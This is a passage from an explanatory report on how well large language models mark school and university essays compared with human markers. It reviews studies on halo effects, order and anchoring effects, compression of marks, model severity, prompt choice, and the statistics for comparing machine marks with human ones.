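| Plot logic | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Vivid wording | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Direct speech | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Expression | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

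The teachers' overall marks correlated most strongly with their scores for plot logic and the main part, and least with those for spelling. The overall marks from GPT-4 and o1 correlated most strongly with expression, and far more strongly with spelling than the teachers' did. Seßler and colleagues warn, mainly about GPT-4, that models may give too much weight to the surface of the language. They describe o1 as closer to the teachers, but its correlation for spelling is the same as GPT-4's.

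These correlations don't show how much weight a marker gave to spelling. If the pupils who spell well also tell better stories, spelling will correlate with the overall mark even for a marker who ignores it. The sample is also small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the correlation between spelling and the overall mark overlap, running from about 0.23 to 0.83 for the teachers and from 0.74 to 0.96 for o1.

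GPT-3.5's marks hardly distinguish between the criteria. *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, where most of the researchers work, describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forming a general impression and then giving similar marks on every criterion. In human markers this is called a halo effect. A formal measurement has to separate this effect from real links between the qualities of an essay, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to do with twelve models.

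### Marks written in sequence

A language model's marks can also be similar because earlier marks influence later ones. When GPT-3.5 marks the conclusion, the text it is continuing already includes its marks for earlier criteria. After a row of fives, it is likely to produce another five, whatever the quality of the conclusion.

LLaMA 3's results fit this explanation. Its repeated marks for the same story were no more alike than its marks for different stories, so the differences between its averages are mostly noise. If it had judged each criterion separately, the noise in one criterion would be unrelated to the noise in another. But its marks for plot logic correlated with its overall marks at 0.80, which suggests that the marks within a reply rose and fell together.

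Experiments on other kinds of text give more direct evidence. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles on four qualities in one reply. Its marks for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.98, while human experts' marks for the same two qualities correlated at 0.32. A strong general impression of a summary could produce this result even if the order of the qualities had no effect, so they also moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5. Position had a small effect in this test, where GPT-3.5's marks for coherence correlated with the experts' at 0.40 when coherence came first and at 0.37 when it came last.

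Position mattered more in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), which shuffled the criteria in prompts that, like the German one, asked for several marks without explanations. Six models marked news summaries and 96 stories written by people, and a criterion's place in the list affected its marks in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between the best and worst position averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts. Seßler and colleagues used one prompt throughout and do not report the order of its criteria, so nobody can tell how much that order affected their results.

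Mentioning an earlier low score can also lower a mark. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, added a note to the prompt saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. They chose the score at random from those below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of eight models gave lower marks with the note, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The experiment does not separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the note.

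o1's marks for different criteria were less alike than GPT-3.5's. Seßler and colleagues suggest that o1 may be larger and better at using the essay itself, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size. Another possibility is that o1, which reasons at length before it replies, settles several marks before writing the first. A simple precaution for any model is to ask for each criterion in a separate prompt, the default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). This prevents one mark from influencing the next, but the model can still form the same general impression each time.

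### Language and content

On average, o1's marks correlated with the teachers' at 0.76 for the four language criteria and 0.52 for the five content criteria. The figures were 0.67 and 0.38 for GPT-4, and 0.47 and 0.29 for GPT-3.5. Correlations were higher for language than for content in all three models that marked consistently, but all three come from one company and marked the same 20 stories.

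The pattern is also less consistent across criteria than the averages suggest. o1 agreed with the teachers better on the headline and the conclusion than on expression, and its lower average on content comes mostly from the introduction and the main part. Without those two, its content average would be 0.67. Both of those criteria mention suspense, which might be hard for a model to judge, but the headline criterion mentions it too.

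With 20 essays, each correlation is very uncertain. The approximate 95 per cent intervals for o1 are 0.58 to 0.92 for spelling, 0.45 to 0.89 for the overall mark, 0.03 to 0.75 for the main part and −0.33 to 0.54 for the introduction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and even Mixtral did better than o1 on the introduction, so o1's correlation of 0.13 may be low partly by chance.

The contrast as a whole is harder to attribute to chance. Of the 126 ways to choose four of the nine criteria, only four give o1 an average correlation as high as the four language criteria do. For GPT-4, only two do. This check treats the criteria as independent, which they are not, so it probably overstates the evidence.

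Even a real contrast could reflect the teachers' marks more than the models' abilities. The teachers' averages varied most on the headline and on spelling (a standard deviation of 1.16 points) and least on the introduction (0.79). A narrow spread lowers correlations, as it did for the Italian projects. Across the nine criteria, o1 generally agreed better with the teachers where their marks were more spread out (a rank correlation of 0.70). This link was much weaker for GPT-4, which did badly on the headline despite the wide spread.

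Teachers may also agree with one another less about an interesting introduction than about spelling. Seßler and colleagues do not report how well the teachers agreed. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), which covers physics exams, found that GPT-4o agreed less with the human markers on the criterion where the markers agreed least with one another. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) found that three readers of Korean essays agreed only weakly about creativity, but also about natural phrasing, which is a matter of language.

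Disagreement among the teachers could explain only part of o1's result on the introduction. If two teachers' marks for introductions correlated at just 0.3, the average of 5.45 teachers' marks would still have a reliability of 0.70, and a perfect grader would correlate with that average at 0.84. Different teachers read different stories, though, so a story that went to strict teachers has a lower reference mark on every criterion.

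Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) did not find the same contrast in a much larger study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They tested models on 1,545 Estonian trial exam essays, each marked by two assessors. The models marked each of the rubric's nine criteria in a separate prompt. The models tested on the Year 9 essays included the same version of GPT-4o that Seßler and colleagues used. The average errors were broadly similar across criteria, with no clear advantage for language.

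The language models did worse on punctuation, spelling and formatting than a scoring system that Karjus and colleagues built from automatic correction tools and trained on the assessors' marks. That system did better partly because it could give fractional marks, while the language models gave only whole ones. The Estonian study also measured average error rather than correlation, and its essays were arguments, whereas the German ones were stories. Models may have seen less Estonian than German in training, which could weaken their grasp of spelling in particular. Still, the result makes it doubtful that language models are generally better at judging language. Newer models have replaced all five in the German study, so its figures may not hold for current ones.

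### Comparing the reasons for a mark

The German prompt asked only for numbers, so the models gave no reasons for their marks. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared written reasons as well as marks. Seven models and a certified examiner used a scale from 0 to 6 to mark e-mails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese. The models' prompts included marked examples. To compare two written reasons, the researchers used software to turn each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

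GPT-4o agreed best with the examiner's marks, with a QWK of 0.86, about the same as the 0.87 between the examiner and a second human rater. o1, the best model in the German study, reached only 0.66, but its reasons were closer to the examiner's. On e-mails where the model and the examiner gave the same mark, the average similarity between their reasons was 0.60 for o1 and 0.45 for GPT-4o.

Hua and colleagues conclude that reasons were more alike when marks matched, but for six of the seven models, average similarity was slightly higher when the marks differed by one point than when they were identical. One of these six comparisons includes only one e-mail with a one-point difference. Four models also gave a very small number of e-mails marks that differed from the examiner's by two points. For all four, similarity was lower on these e-mails than when the marks matched, though only barely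 for Claude.

The measure is crude because two explanations can use much the same words about grammar and task completion but describe different faults. Hua and colleagues also deleted all non-English characters before comparing the explanations, which removed any Chinese phrases that a marker had quoted from a student's e-mail as evidence.

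## 761 assignments from three UK universities

Seßler and colleagues gave their models one short prompt and 20 stories, so their results could depend heavily on that prompt or those stories. Corsi and colleagues used 761 undergraduate assignments and 27 prompts to find out whether a grader that does well at one university also does well at another. Students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham wrote the assignments for psychology degrees, and staff marked them in the usual way. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked them again. The study used Flash because Google limited the use of its larger Gemini models too tightly for a job of this size.

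### The assignments and the prompts

The assignments came from 125 volunteers, about six from each, and covered 50 modules. Cambridge supplied only exam essays, while the other two universities also supplied research reports and other formats. Average length ranged from 1,325 words at Cambridge to 1,730 at Manchester Met. All three universities mark out of 100 but allow only certain marks. Between 60 and 69, for example, staff can give only 62, 65 or 68. A mark of 70 or more is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second and 40 to 49 a Third. Each assignment has a single official mark, so the data don't show how often two markers at the same university would have agreed.

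Every prompt told the model that it was an experienced examiner at the relevant university. Three parts of the prompt each had three versions, which makes 27 combinations.

| Part of the prompt | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | None | One line on each degree class, plus the names of the criteria | The university's full rubric |
| Calibration help | None | The percentage of earlier assignments in each degree class | The same percentages, plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle |
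| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then combine the judgements | Choose a degree class, then a mark within it |

For the second and third strategies, the prompt told the model to do its reasoning without writing it out.

Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments to choose the prompt with the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) for each model, and kept the other 608 for the test. RMSE is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mark and the human one. Like mean absolute error, it is measured in marks, but large gaps count for more. Testing on separate assignments keeps the choice of the best prompt from inflating the results.

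### Agreement at each university

The lower rows of this table are for a weighted average of the three models' marks, in which a model counts for more if it had been more accurate at that university on the 153 assignments.

| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test set | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| Standard deviation of human marks | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Best QWK, any method | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
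| Best QWK, single model | 0.609 (GPT) | 0.334 (Claude) | 0.409 (Claude) |
| Best rank correlation, single model | 0.67 (GPT) | 0.43 (Claude) | 0.46 (Claude) |
| Weighted average: mean absolute error | 5.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Weighted average: RMSE | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Weighted average: same degree class as staff | 63% | 35% | 53% |

No model or combination of models reached the 0.70 threshold at any of the three universities. GPT had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. Its rank correlation at Cambridge was within the range earlier studies found between human markers, while the best correlations at the other two were near or below the bottom of that range.

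The results look worse when measured by proportional reduction in mean-squared error. Compared with giving every assignment its university's average mark, the weighted average of the models reduces the squared error by about 34 per cent at Cambridge, 12 per cent at Manchester Met and 8 per cent at Nottingham. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT each had an RMSE of 7.6, whereas giving every assignment a mark of 63 would have produced an RMSE of about 7.0. Much of the models' error there came from marking work about three to four points too low.

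### Why the grade mix explains so little

All three models were most accurate on work that staff had marked in the low 60s. They will therefore make smaller errors at a university that gives many such marks, even if they judge its work no better. In May 2026 the researchers suspected that this explained the differences between universities, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. This was plausible, since 53 per cent of the Cambridge test assignments had marks in the 60s, compared with 36 per cent at Manchester Met.

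Corsi and colleagues later tested it with a method that demographers use to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. A university's mean absolute error is the average of its errors within each degree class, weighted by that class's share of assignments. Two universities can therefore differ because their shares differ or because their errors within classes differ. The method measures the first effect by multiplying the difference in shares by the average of the two universities' errors, and the second by multiplying the difference in errors by the average of their shares. The two effects add up exactly to the gap between the universities' mean absolute errors.

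The gap between Manchester Met and Cambridge was 3.1 points. Grade mix explained 0.4 points, or about an eighth, and the other 2.7 came from larger errors at Manchester Met within the same degree classes. For work in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. This class made up about 45 per cent of the work, averaged across the two universities, so it contributed 0.45 × 3.0, or about 1.3 points, to the gap. Using narrower five-point bands raised the share explained by grade mix to only 15 per cent.

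Nottingham had the same mean absolute error as Cambridge because two differences nearly offset each other. Nottingham's mix of grades reduced the models' error by 0.72 points, but their errors within classes were 0.78 points larger. QWK was still much lower at Nottingham, where the human marks vary least.

Nobody knows why the Manchester Met assignments were harder to mark. The type of work does not seem to explain it, because average error there ranged only from 7.7 to 9.1 points across four types, though the models marked research reports too low by 6.0 points on average, compared with 1.4 for essays. Exams may be easier to mark than coursework, but Cambridge was the only university that supplied nothing but exam essays, so the data cannot separate that effect from other differences between universities. Staff at Manchester Met may also have marked less consistently, which would raise the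 measured error even if the models judged the work there as well as they did elsewhere.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that a university should test a grader on its own assignments before using it, and again whenever the model changes. Their results support this advice whatever the cause of the gap, because a department that had seen only the Cambridge results would have expected far better agreement than Manchester Met got.

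### What the 27 prompts changed

The choice of prompt affected Gemini much more than the other models. On the 153 assignments, Gemini's RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across prompts, compared with 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude and 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT.

No prompt was best for all three models, but Gemini's best prompt was almost as accurate for the other two as their own best prompts. Its RMSE was only 0.4 marks higher for Claude and 0.2 higher for GPT. The prompt had no rubric, gave the percentage of marks in each degree class, and asked the model to judge each criterion in turn.

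The full rubric helped none of the models. Averaged over the other parts of the prompt, it changed Claude's and GPT's mean absolute error by less than 0.1 marks compared with no rubric, and it raised Gemini's by 1.26. It hurt Gemini most when the model gave a mark directly, where RMSE averaged 11.6 with the full rubric and 9.2 without one. Judging the criteria one at a time or choosing a degree class first reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

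This need not contradict Nagl, who argued for analytic rubrics written for a specific task. Here, each university's rubric had to cover everything from exam essays to research reports. Cambridge's criteria included "argument and analysis" and "use of sources". A model trained on many discussions of good essays may gain little from being told that a First needs excellent command of the material. The experiment did not test a rubric listing what a good answer to a particular question should contain, so it did not measure whether one would have helped.

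Telling the models how earlier marks were distributed reduced mean absolute error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did not help GPT, which already marked too low and then marked another 0.9 points lower. The percentages given in the prompt came from the same 153 assignments that the researchers used to measure these errors, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit of including them.

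The third version of the calibration help also included a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle of the scale, and an instruction to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. Adding this warning raised Claude's mean absolute error by 0.21 marks. It raised Gemini's and GPT's errors slightly, by amounts that could be chance. GPT's best prompt included the warning, but it beat a prompt without it by only 0.02 marks. Corsi and colleagues report how the warning changed the size and direction of errors, but not how it changed the spread of marks. The models could have used more of the scale and still made larger errors if they gave high or low marks to the wrong assignments.

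The best prompt at one university was usually not the best at another. Gemini's best prompt overall ranked only 18th of 27 at Cambridge, where a prompt with the full rubric came first. But that ranking was based on only 27 assignments, and the differences between neighbouring prompts were tiny. Corsi and colleagues warn that a prompt may have come first at a university by chance, so they used one prompt per model at all three. The evidence that models respond differently to the same prompt change is much stronger than the evidence that universities need different prompts.

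### How far the models compressed the scale

The three models' average marks were between 59.8 and 62.0, and their marks clustered around that level at every university. The standard deviation of their marks was between 46 and 83 per cent of that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. The table gives the average error at each level of human mark.

| Mark from staff | Average machine mark minus staff mark |
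|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

When two assignments differed by 10 points in the human marks, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. On the best-fit line for the models' weighted average, an assignment that staff gave 45 (a Third) would get about 56 (a lower second), and one that they gave 75 (a First) would get about 64 (an upper second).

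Compression is only one reason for this flattening. The slope of the line equals the correlation between the two sets of marks multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 for the weighted average and a ratio of about 0.56, which give the slope of 0.27. If the models had used the scale as widely as staff did but the correlation had stayed the same, a 10-point difference in staff marks would still have shrunk to 4.8 points. Random error in the staff marks flattens the line further and can make a grader look more compressed than it is.

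### Why averaging the models did not help

Corsi and colleagues combined the three models' marks in four ways to try to get the benefit of second marking: a simple average, the weighted average, the median, and a method that used each model's estimated probability for every permitted mark. None reliably beat the best single model. At Cambridge, for example, the weighted average's QWK was 0.002 lower than GPT's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.062 to 0.074. The study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the assignments as independent although each student wrote about six.

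The main advantage of averaging is that a university doesn't have to guess which model will suit it. At each of the three universities, the simple average did about as well as the best model, which was not always the same one.

Averaging failed because the models made similar errors. All three marks were too low on 43.3 per cent of assignments and too high on 20.1 per cent, so the models erred in the same direction on 63.4 per cent. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 18.8 per cent. The researchers calculated that figure by multiplying together the three models' shares of marks that were too low, doing the same for marks that were too high, and adding the two results. Random variation between runs did not explain the failure. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, its marks hardly changed, although GPT moved 13 per cent of the assignments into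 a different degree class at least once.

Averaging the three models' grades could reduce error only slightly because their errors were highly correlated, at 0.90 to 0.93. If three graders' errors have the same variance and each pair correlates at c, the variance of the averaged error is (1 + 2c) ÷ 3 times the variance for one grader. This is a third when c is 0, but when c is 0.92, averaging removes only 5 per cent of the variance and reduces the typical error by less than 3 per cent. The actual reduction was close to this, with an RMSE over all 608 assignments of 9.5 or 9.6 for each model and 9.3 for their average. If the errors had been independent, the average's RMSE would have been about 6, and most of the remaining error would have been random error that a larger panel could reduce further.

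These correlations don't prove that the models share a bias, because each model's error is measured against the same human mark. If a member of staff marked an essay too high, three perfect graders would all appear to mark it too low, so human mistakes alone can make the models' errors correlate. Corsi and colleagues adjusted for the human mark, and the correlations dropped to between 0.74 and 0.78. But the models' marks would still rise together after the adjustment if all three gave credit for a real strength that the human marker had missed. Compression is better evidence of a shared fault, since all three models compressed their marks at all three universities.

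The three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with staff. Corsi and colleagues take this as a sign that consensus among models does not indicate accuracy. The comparison between universities is weaker evidence than it seems, because their measure of agreement also rises when assignments vary more in quality, and Manchester Met's had the widest range of marks. But the models' errors were correlated, which supports the same conclusion. If a university checked one model's marks with a second model, the second would often repeat the first one's mistake.

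### Adding marks and stretching the scale

The models' severity was easy to correct. Corsi and colleagues calculated how far each model's average mark fell below the human average on the 153 assignments, then added that amount to its marks on the other 608. Adding 3.9 points to Claude's marks reduced its mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised its QWK over all three universities from 0.393 to 0.459. GPT's error fell by about 0.37 points. Gemini, the least severe model, did not reliably improve.

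They then tried to undo the compression by multiplying each mark's distance from the average by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university, so that the marks had the same spread as the human marks. Claude's QWK rose to 0.491, but its mean absolute error also rose, to 7.58, which is worse than with no correction. Stretching raises any above-average mark, which brings a strong essay closer to the right mark but moves a weak essay further from it.

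The statistics from the first section show when it helps to stretch the model's marks to match the average and spread of the human marks. Let s be the standard deviation of the human marks and r the correlation between the human marks and the model's. Stretched marks have a mean squared error of 2s²(1 − r). Giving every assignment the average human mark has a mean squared error of s², so stretched marks are more accurate only if r is above 0.5. The weighted average's rank correlation with staff was 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Met, so only Cambridge is clearly above 0.5.

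By the same reasoning, some compression makes sense for an uncertain grader. Squared error is smallest when the grader's standard deviation is r times the human one, or about 0.48 times here. The models' ratio of 0.56 is already close to that, so a wider spread could reduce their errors only if they ranked the assignments better. Corsi and colleagues also chose the prompts by RMSE, which favours marks near the middle, so a different criterion might have selected prompts with less compression and a higher QWK.

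### Language features and their limits

To see what the marks depended on, Corsi and colleagues used software to measure 33 features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling errors. The human marks correlated reliably with five of the features, and the weighted average of the models' marks correlated reliably with 20, always in the same direction as the human marks. Many features measure nearly the same thing, so the researchers condensed them into six components. Together with the student's university, these components explained 38.5 per cent of the variance in the weighted average and 11.1 per cent of the variance in the human marks.

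Averaging removes some of each model's peculiarities, which makes the result easier to predict. The figure for single models was still 32.0 to 36.5 per cent. The University of Cambridge described the models as "oversensitive to linguistic features" when it announced the project's earlier results.

The two percentages are shares of very different totals, though. The published averages and errors give an estimated variance of about 104 for the human marks and about 33 for the weighted average. 11.1 per cent of the first and 38.5 per cent of the second are both about 12. The language features and the university therefore made about as much difference, in marks, to staff as to the models. The coefficients for the main components support this. A one-unit increase in the component for length and information went with 0.98 more marks from staff and 0.84 more from the models, and for vocabulary the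 figures were 0.58 and 0.73.

The larger difference is in the variance that the language features don't capture, which is large in human marks and much smaller in the models' marks. Some of that human variation must be inconsistency between markers. Some presumably reflects judgement of content, such as whether an argument works or a study has been understood, and a grader that misses this would produce the narrow, predictable marks that Corsi and colleagues observed. They had only one human mark per assignment, so they could not separate inconsistency from judgement of content.

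One component, which combines sentence complexity and reading difficulty, had a coefficient of 0.34 for the models' weighted average and 0.01 for staff marks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for staff runs from about −0.32 to 0.34, so the human marks may depend on it almost as much. The models' marks had stronger correlations than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Met and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. All of these results are correlational, since the researchers did not change the language of any assignments while keeping the content the same.

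### Compression in bioscience and at West Point

Two other studies of university essays found the same compression with different models and students. The earlier one, *Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024), compared ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o with eight instructors at West Point, the US military academy. The instructors and both models used the same detailed rubric to mark 186 essays from an introductory psychology course. The average mark from ChatGPT 3.5 was higher than the instructors' average, while 4o's was close to it. Both models were more lenient than the instructors on weak essays and stricter on strong ones.

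The effect looks smaller in Wetzler and colleagues' study than at the UK universities. ChatGPT 4o's marks were about four points above the instructors' in the lowest quarter of essays and nearly five points below them in the highest quarter. But Wetzler and colleagues sorted their essays by the average of the human and machine marks, whereas Corsi and colleagues sorted theirs by the human mark alone. Sorting by the average produces a smaller gap at each end, because an essay needs fairly extreme marks from both graders to land there. It also gives better evidence of compression, because if the two sets of marks had the same spread, the difference between them would not tend overall to rise or fall with their average, even if they correlated poorly.

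Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the strongest compression of the three. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 essays of about 1,500 words from a first-year bioscience module at a UK university. Each model marked the essays on seven criteria, and the researchers combined those marks into an overall mark using the module's weights. The overall marks averaged between 3.6 points below and 7.3 points above the human average of 66.1, depending on the model and the prompt. Marks for single criteria differed more from the human marks. In one set-up, ChatGPT-4o's marks for content averaged 16 points above the human ones.

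The models gave strong and weak essays nearly the same marks. They would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Across all criteria, a difference of 10 points in the human marks went with a difference of only 0.4 points in the models' marks, compared with 2.5 to 3 in the psychology study.

The human marks probably explain part of this contrast. Only one person marked each bioscience essay, and one person's mark for a single criterion is likely to contain more error than a moderated mark for a whole assignment. Kay and colleagues also picked essays to cover a wide range of marks, and very high or low marks are more likely than most to partly reflect the marker rather than the essay. They recommend that future studies compare models with a consensus of several markers.

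Their experiment also tests whether a model marks better after seeing how local staff mark, which Corsi and colleagues did not cover. They tried four set-ups with each model. In the simplest, the model had only the rubric and the essay. In the second, it marked the essays one after another in the same conversation. In the other two, the researchers also gave it human marks, either alone or with the marker's written feedback.

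Marking in one conversation produced the highest marks and the narrowest spread. The standard deviation on individual criteria was 5.3 to 5.8 points below that of human markers, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 in the simplest set-up. Earlier marks in the conversation may have pulled later ones towards them, as can happen when a model marks several criteria in one reply, but Kay and colleagues did not test for this. Supplying human marks reduced the shortfall to between 4.0 and 4.7 points, which was still larger than in the simplest set-up, where the models had no human marks. Overall marks also stayed two to five points too high on average.

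Marked examples helped GPT-4 far more at Duolingo, where the essays were short and tested only English. The bioscience essays were much longer, answered 21 different questions and required subject knowledge, so a marked essay on one question may have been little guide to what a good answer to another should contain.

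## Twelve models compared as raters: severity, halo effects and version changes

Specialists in human marking measure each marker's severity, halo effect and stability as well as agreement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, applies these methods to twelve language models. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any data, and reported the failed hypotheses as fully as the others.

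### Every model marks every essay

The models marked 2,377 essays from two public collections. Essay-BR supplied 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. The ENEM rubric has five criteria, including formal written Portuguese and the use of arguments. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays came from ASAP and answer four of its eight questions. Two trained raters had independently marked each ASAP essay.

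Six of the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, three were Amazon's Nova models, two were Meta's Llama models and one was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model marked every essay three times from a rubric alone and returned only numbers. The whole study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

When different teachers mark different essays, as in the German study, a low average can come from a harsh teacher or from weak essays. If every model marks every essay, differences between the models' averages can only come from the models. Suppose model A gives two essays 600 and 500, and model B gives them 500 and 360. B's average is 120 points lower because B is more severe. The first essay's average is 120 points higher than the second's because these two models judge it to be better. If only severity and essay quality affected the marks, A would have given 610 and 490, and B 490 and 370. Each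 actual mark differs from these by 10 points, which could reflect a real disagreement about the essays or random variation. Repeating the marking can distinguish the two, because a real disagreement recurs every time.

The same calculation for all twelve models and the 977 Brazilian essays gives these results.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
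| Differences between essays | 60% | 121 |
| Severity of the models | 17% | 64 |
| Disagreement about particular essays or topics | 15% | 61 |
| Random variation between runs | 8% | 43 |

The first row measures only what the models agree on. If they all make the same error, as the models at the UK universities seemed to, it appears in that row as a difference between essays.

### Severity

Sunkavalli measured severity as the average difference between a model's marks and the human marks.

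| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
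| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The most lenient and most severe models differ by 219 points, or 44 points per criterion, which is more than one full level of the rubric. Yet all twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores severity, so Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can both have a correlation of 0.53 although their marks are 149 points apart on average. QWK is affected by severity but is a poor guide to it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher QWK than Qwen3-32B despite being 92 points harsher.

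Trained human raters differ much less than the models, at least on ASAP. The two human raters' average marks were 0.7 to 1.0 per cent of the scale apart, depending on the question, while the most lenient and most severe models were 15 to 33 per cent apart. Eleven models tend to have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was 8 to 15 times larger. However, this comparison uses only two sets of human marks per question, and if each set came from a team rather than one person, differences between harsh and lenient members would have partly cancelled out.

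A model's severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model on the Brazilian essays, but on the first ASAP question its marks were too low by 27 per cent of the scale. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones on the Brazilian essays made some models harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks. A correction for severity that works for one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

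To test whether the rubric's wording mattered, Sunkavalli had the models mark some of the essays again with a paraphrased version. In Portuguese, the order of the models from lenient to severe hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. This statistic is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so only about three of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 models swapped places. In English, τ was 0.56, which means about 12 pairs did. The English order was probably easier to disturb because, on the first ASAP question, nine of the 11 models were within seven percentage points of one another, so a small change in severity could move a model several places.

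### The Brazilian human marks

The human marks for the Brazilian essays are less trustworthy than those for ASAP. They come from websites where pupils submit practice essays, and one unknown marker scored each essay. Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024), in *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, had two experienced graders re-mark the essays from one of these websites. The graders' total marks agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.69, but with the website's marks at only 0.39 and 0.49. The typical gap (RMSE) was 128 points between the two graders, and 264 and 238 points between each grader and the website. Barbosa, Silveira and Mauá (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore ignored the website's marks when testing language models on these essays.

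Most of Essay-BR comes from a second website, whose marks the graders did not check. Silveira and colleagues found that this site gives more high marks than the official exam does, either because weak essays rarely appear there or because its markers are generous. They also found that some texts in Essay-BR still contain website markers' comments, which a model could read.

Converting the human marks may also have made the models look harsher. Some website marks were not on the official scale, so Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, in *Essay-BR*, changed 20 to 40, 50 to 80, 100 to 120 and 150 to 160, raising the human mark each time.

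These problems don't affect Sunkavalli's 219-point range, which compares the models only with one another. The claim that 11 of the 12 models were too severe does depend on the human marks, though all 11 models tested on ASAP were also harsher than its trained raters on every question. Random errors in the human marks probably lower the correlations. On ASAP, the two raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77, and the best model for each question correlated with one of them at 0.51 to 0.69.

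### Regression to the mean

Random errors in human marks can also make a grader seem to compress the scale when it doesn't. On the Brazilian essays, the models' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. The marks at the UK universities showed the same pattern, but even an error-free grader would produce it if the human marks contained random errors.

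An error-free grader would give every piece of work its true score, so its marks would vary less than human marks, which also contain random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in human marks that comes from true scores. If reliability is 0.6, the standard deviation of the error-free grader's marks is √0.6, or about 0.77, times that of the human marks.

The effect looks even larger when a researcher sorts essays by their human marks. Essays with very high marks tend to be good, but their marks also tend to include a positive error. Schmukle (2025) explains in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* that the best estimate of a true score is therefore closer to the average than the observed score, with the distance from the average multiplied by the reliability. Suppose the average mark is 600 and reliability is 0.6. Essays that people gave 800 have an average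 true score of 720, and essays they gave 400 have an average true score of 480. An error-free grader would appear to mark the strong essays 80 points too low and the weak ones 80 points too high.

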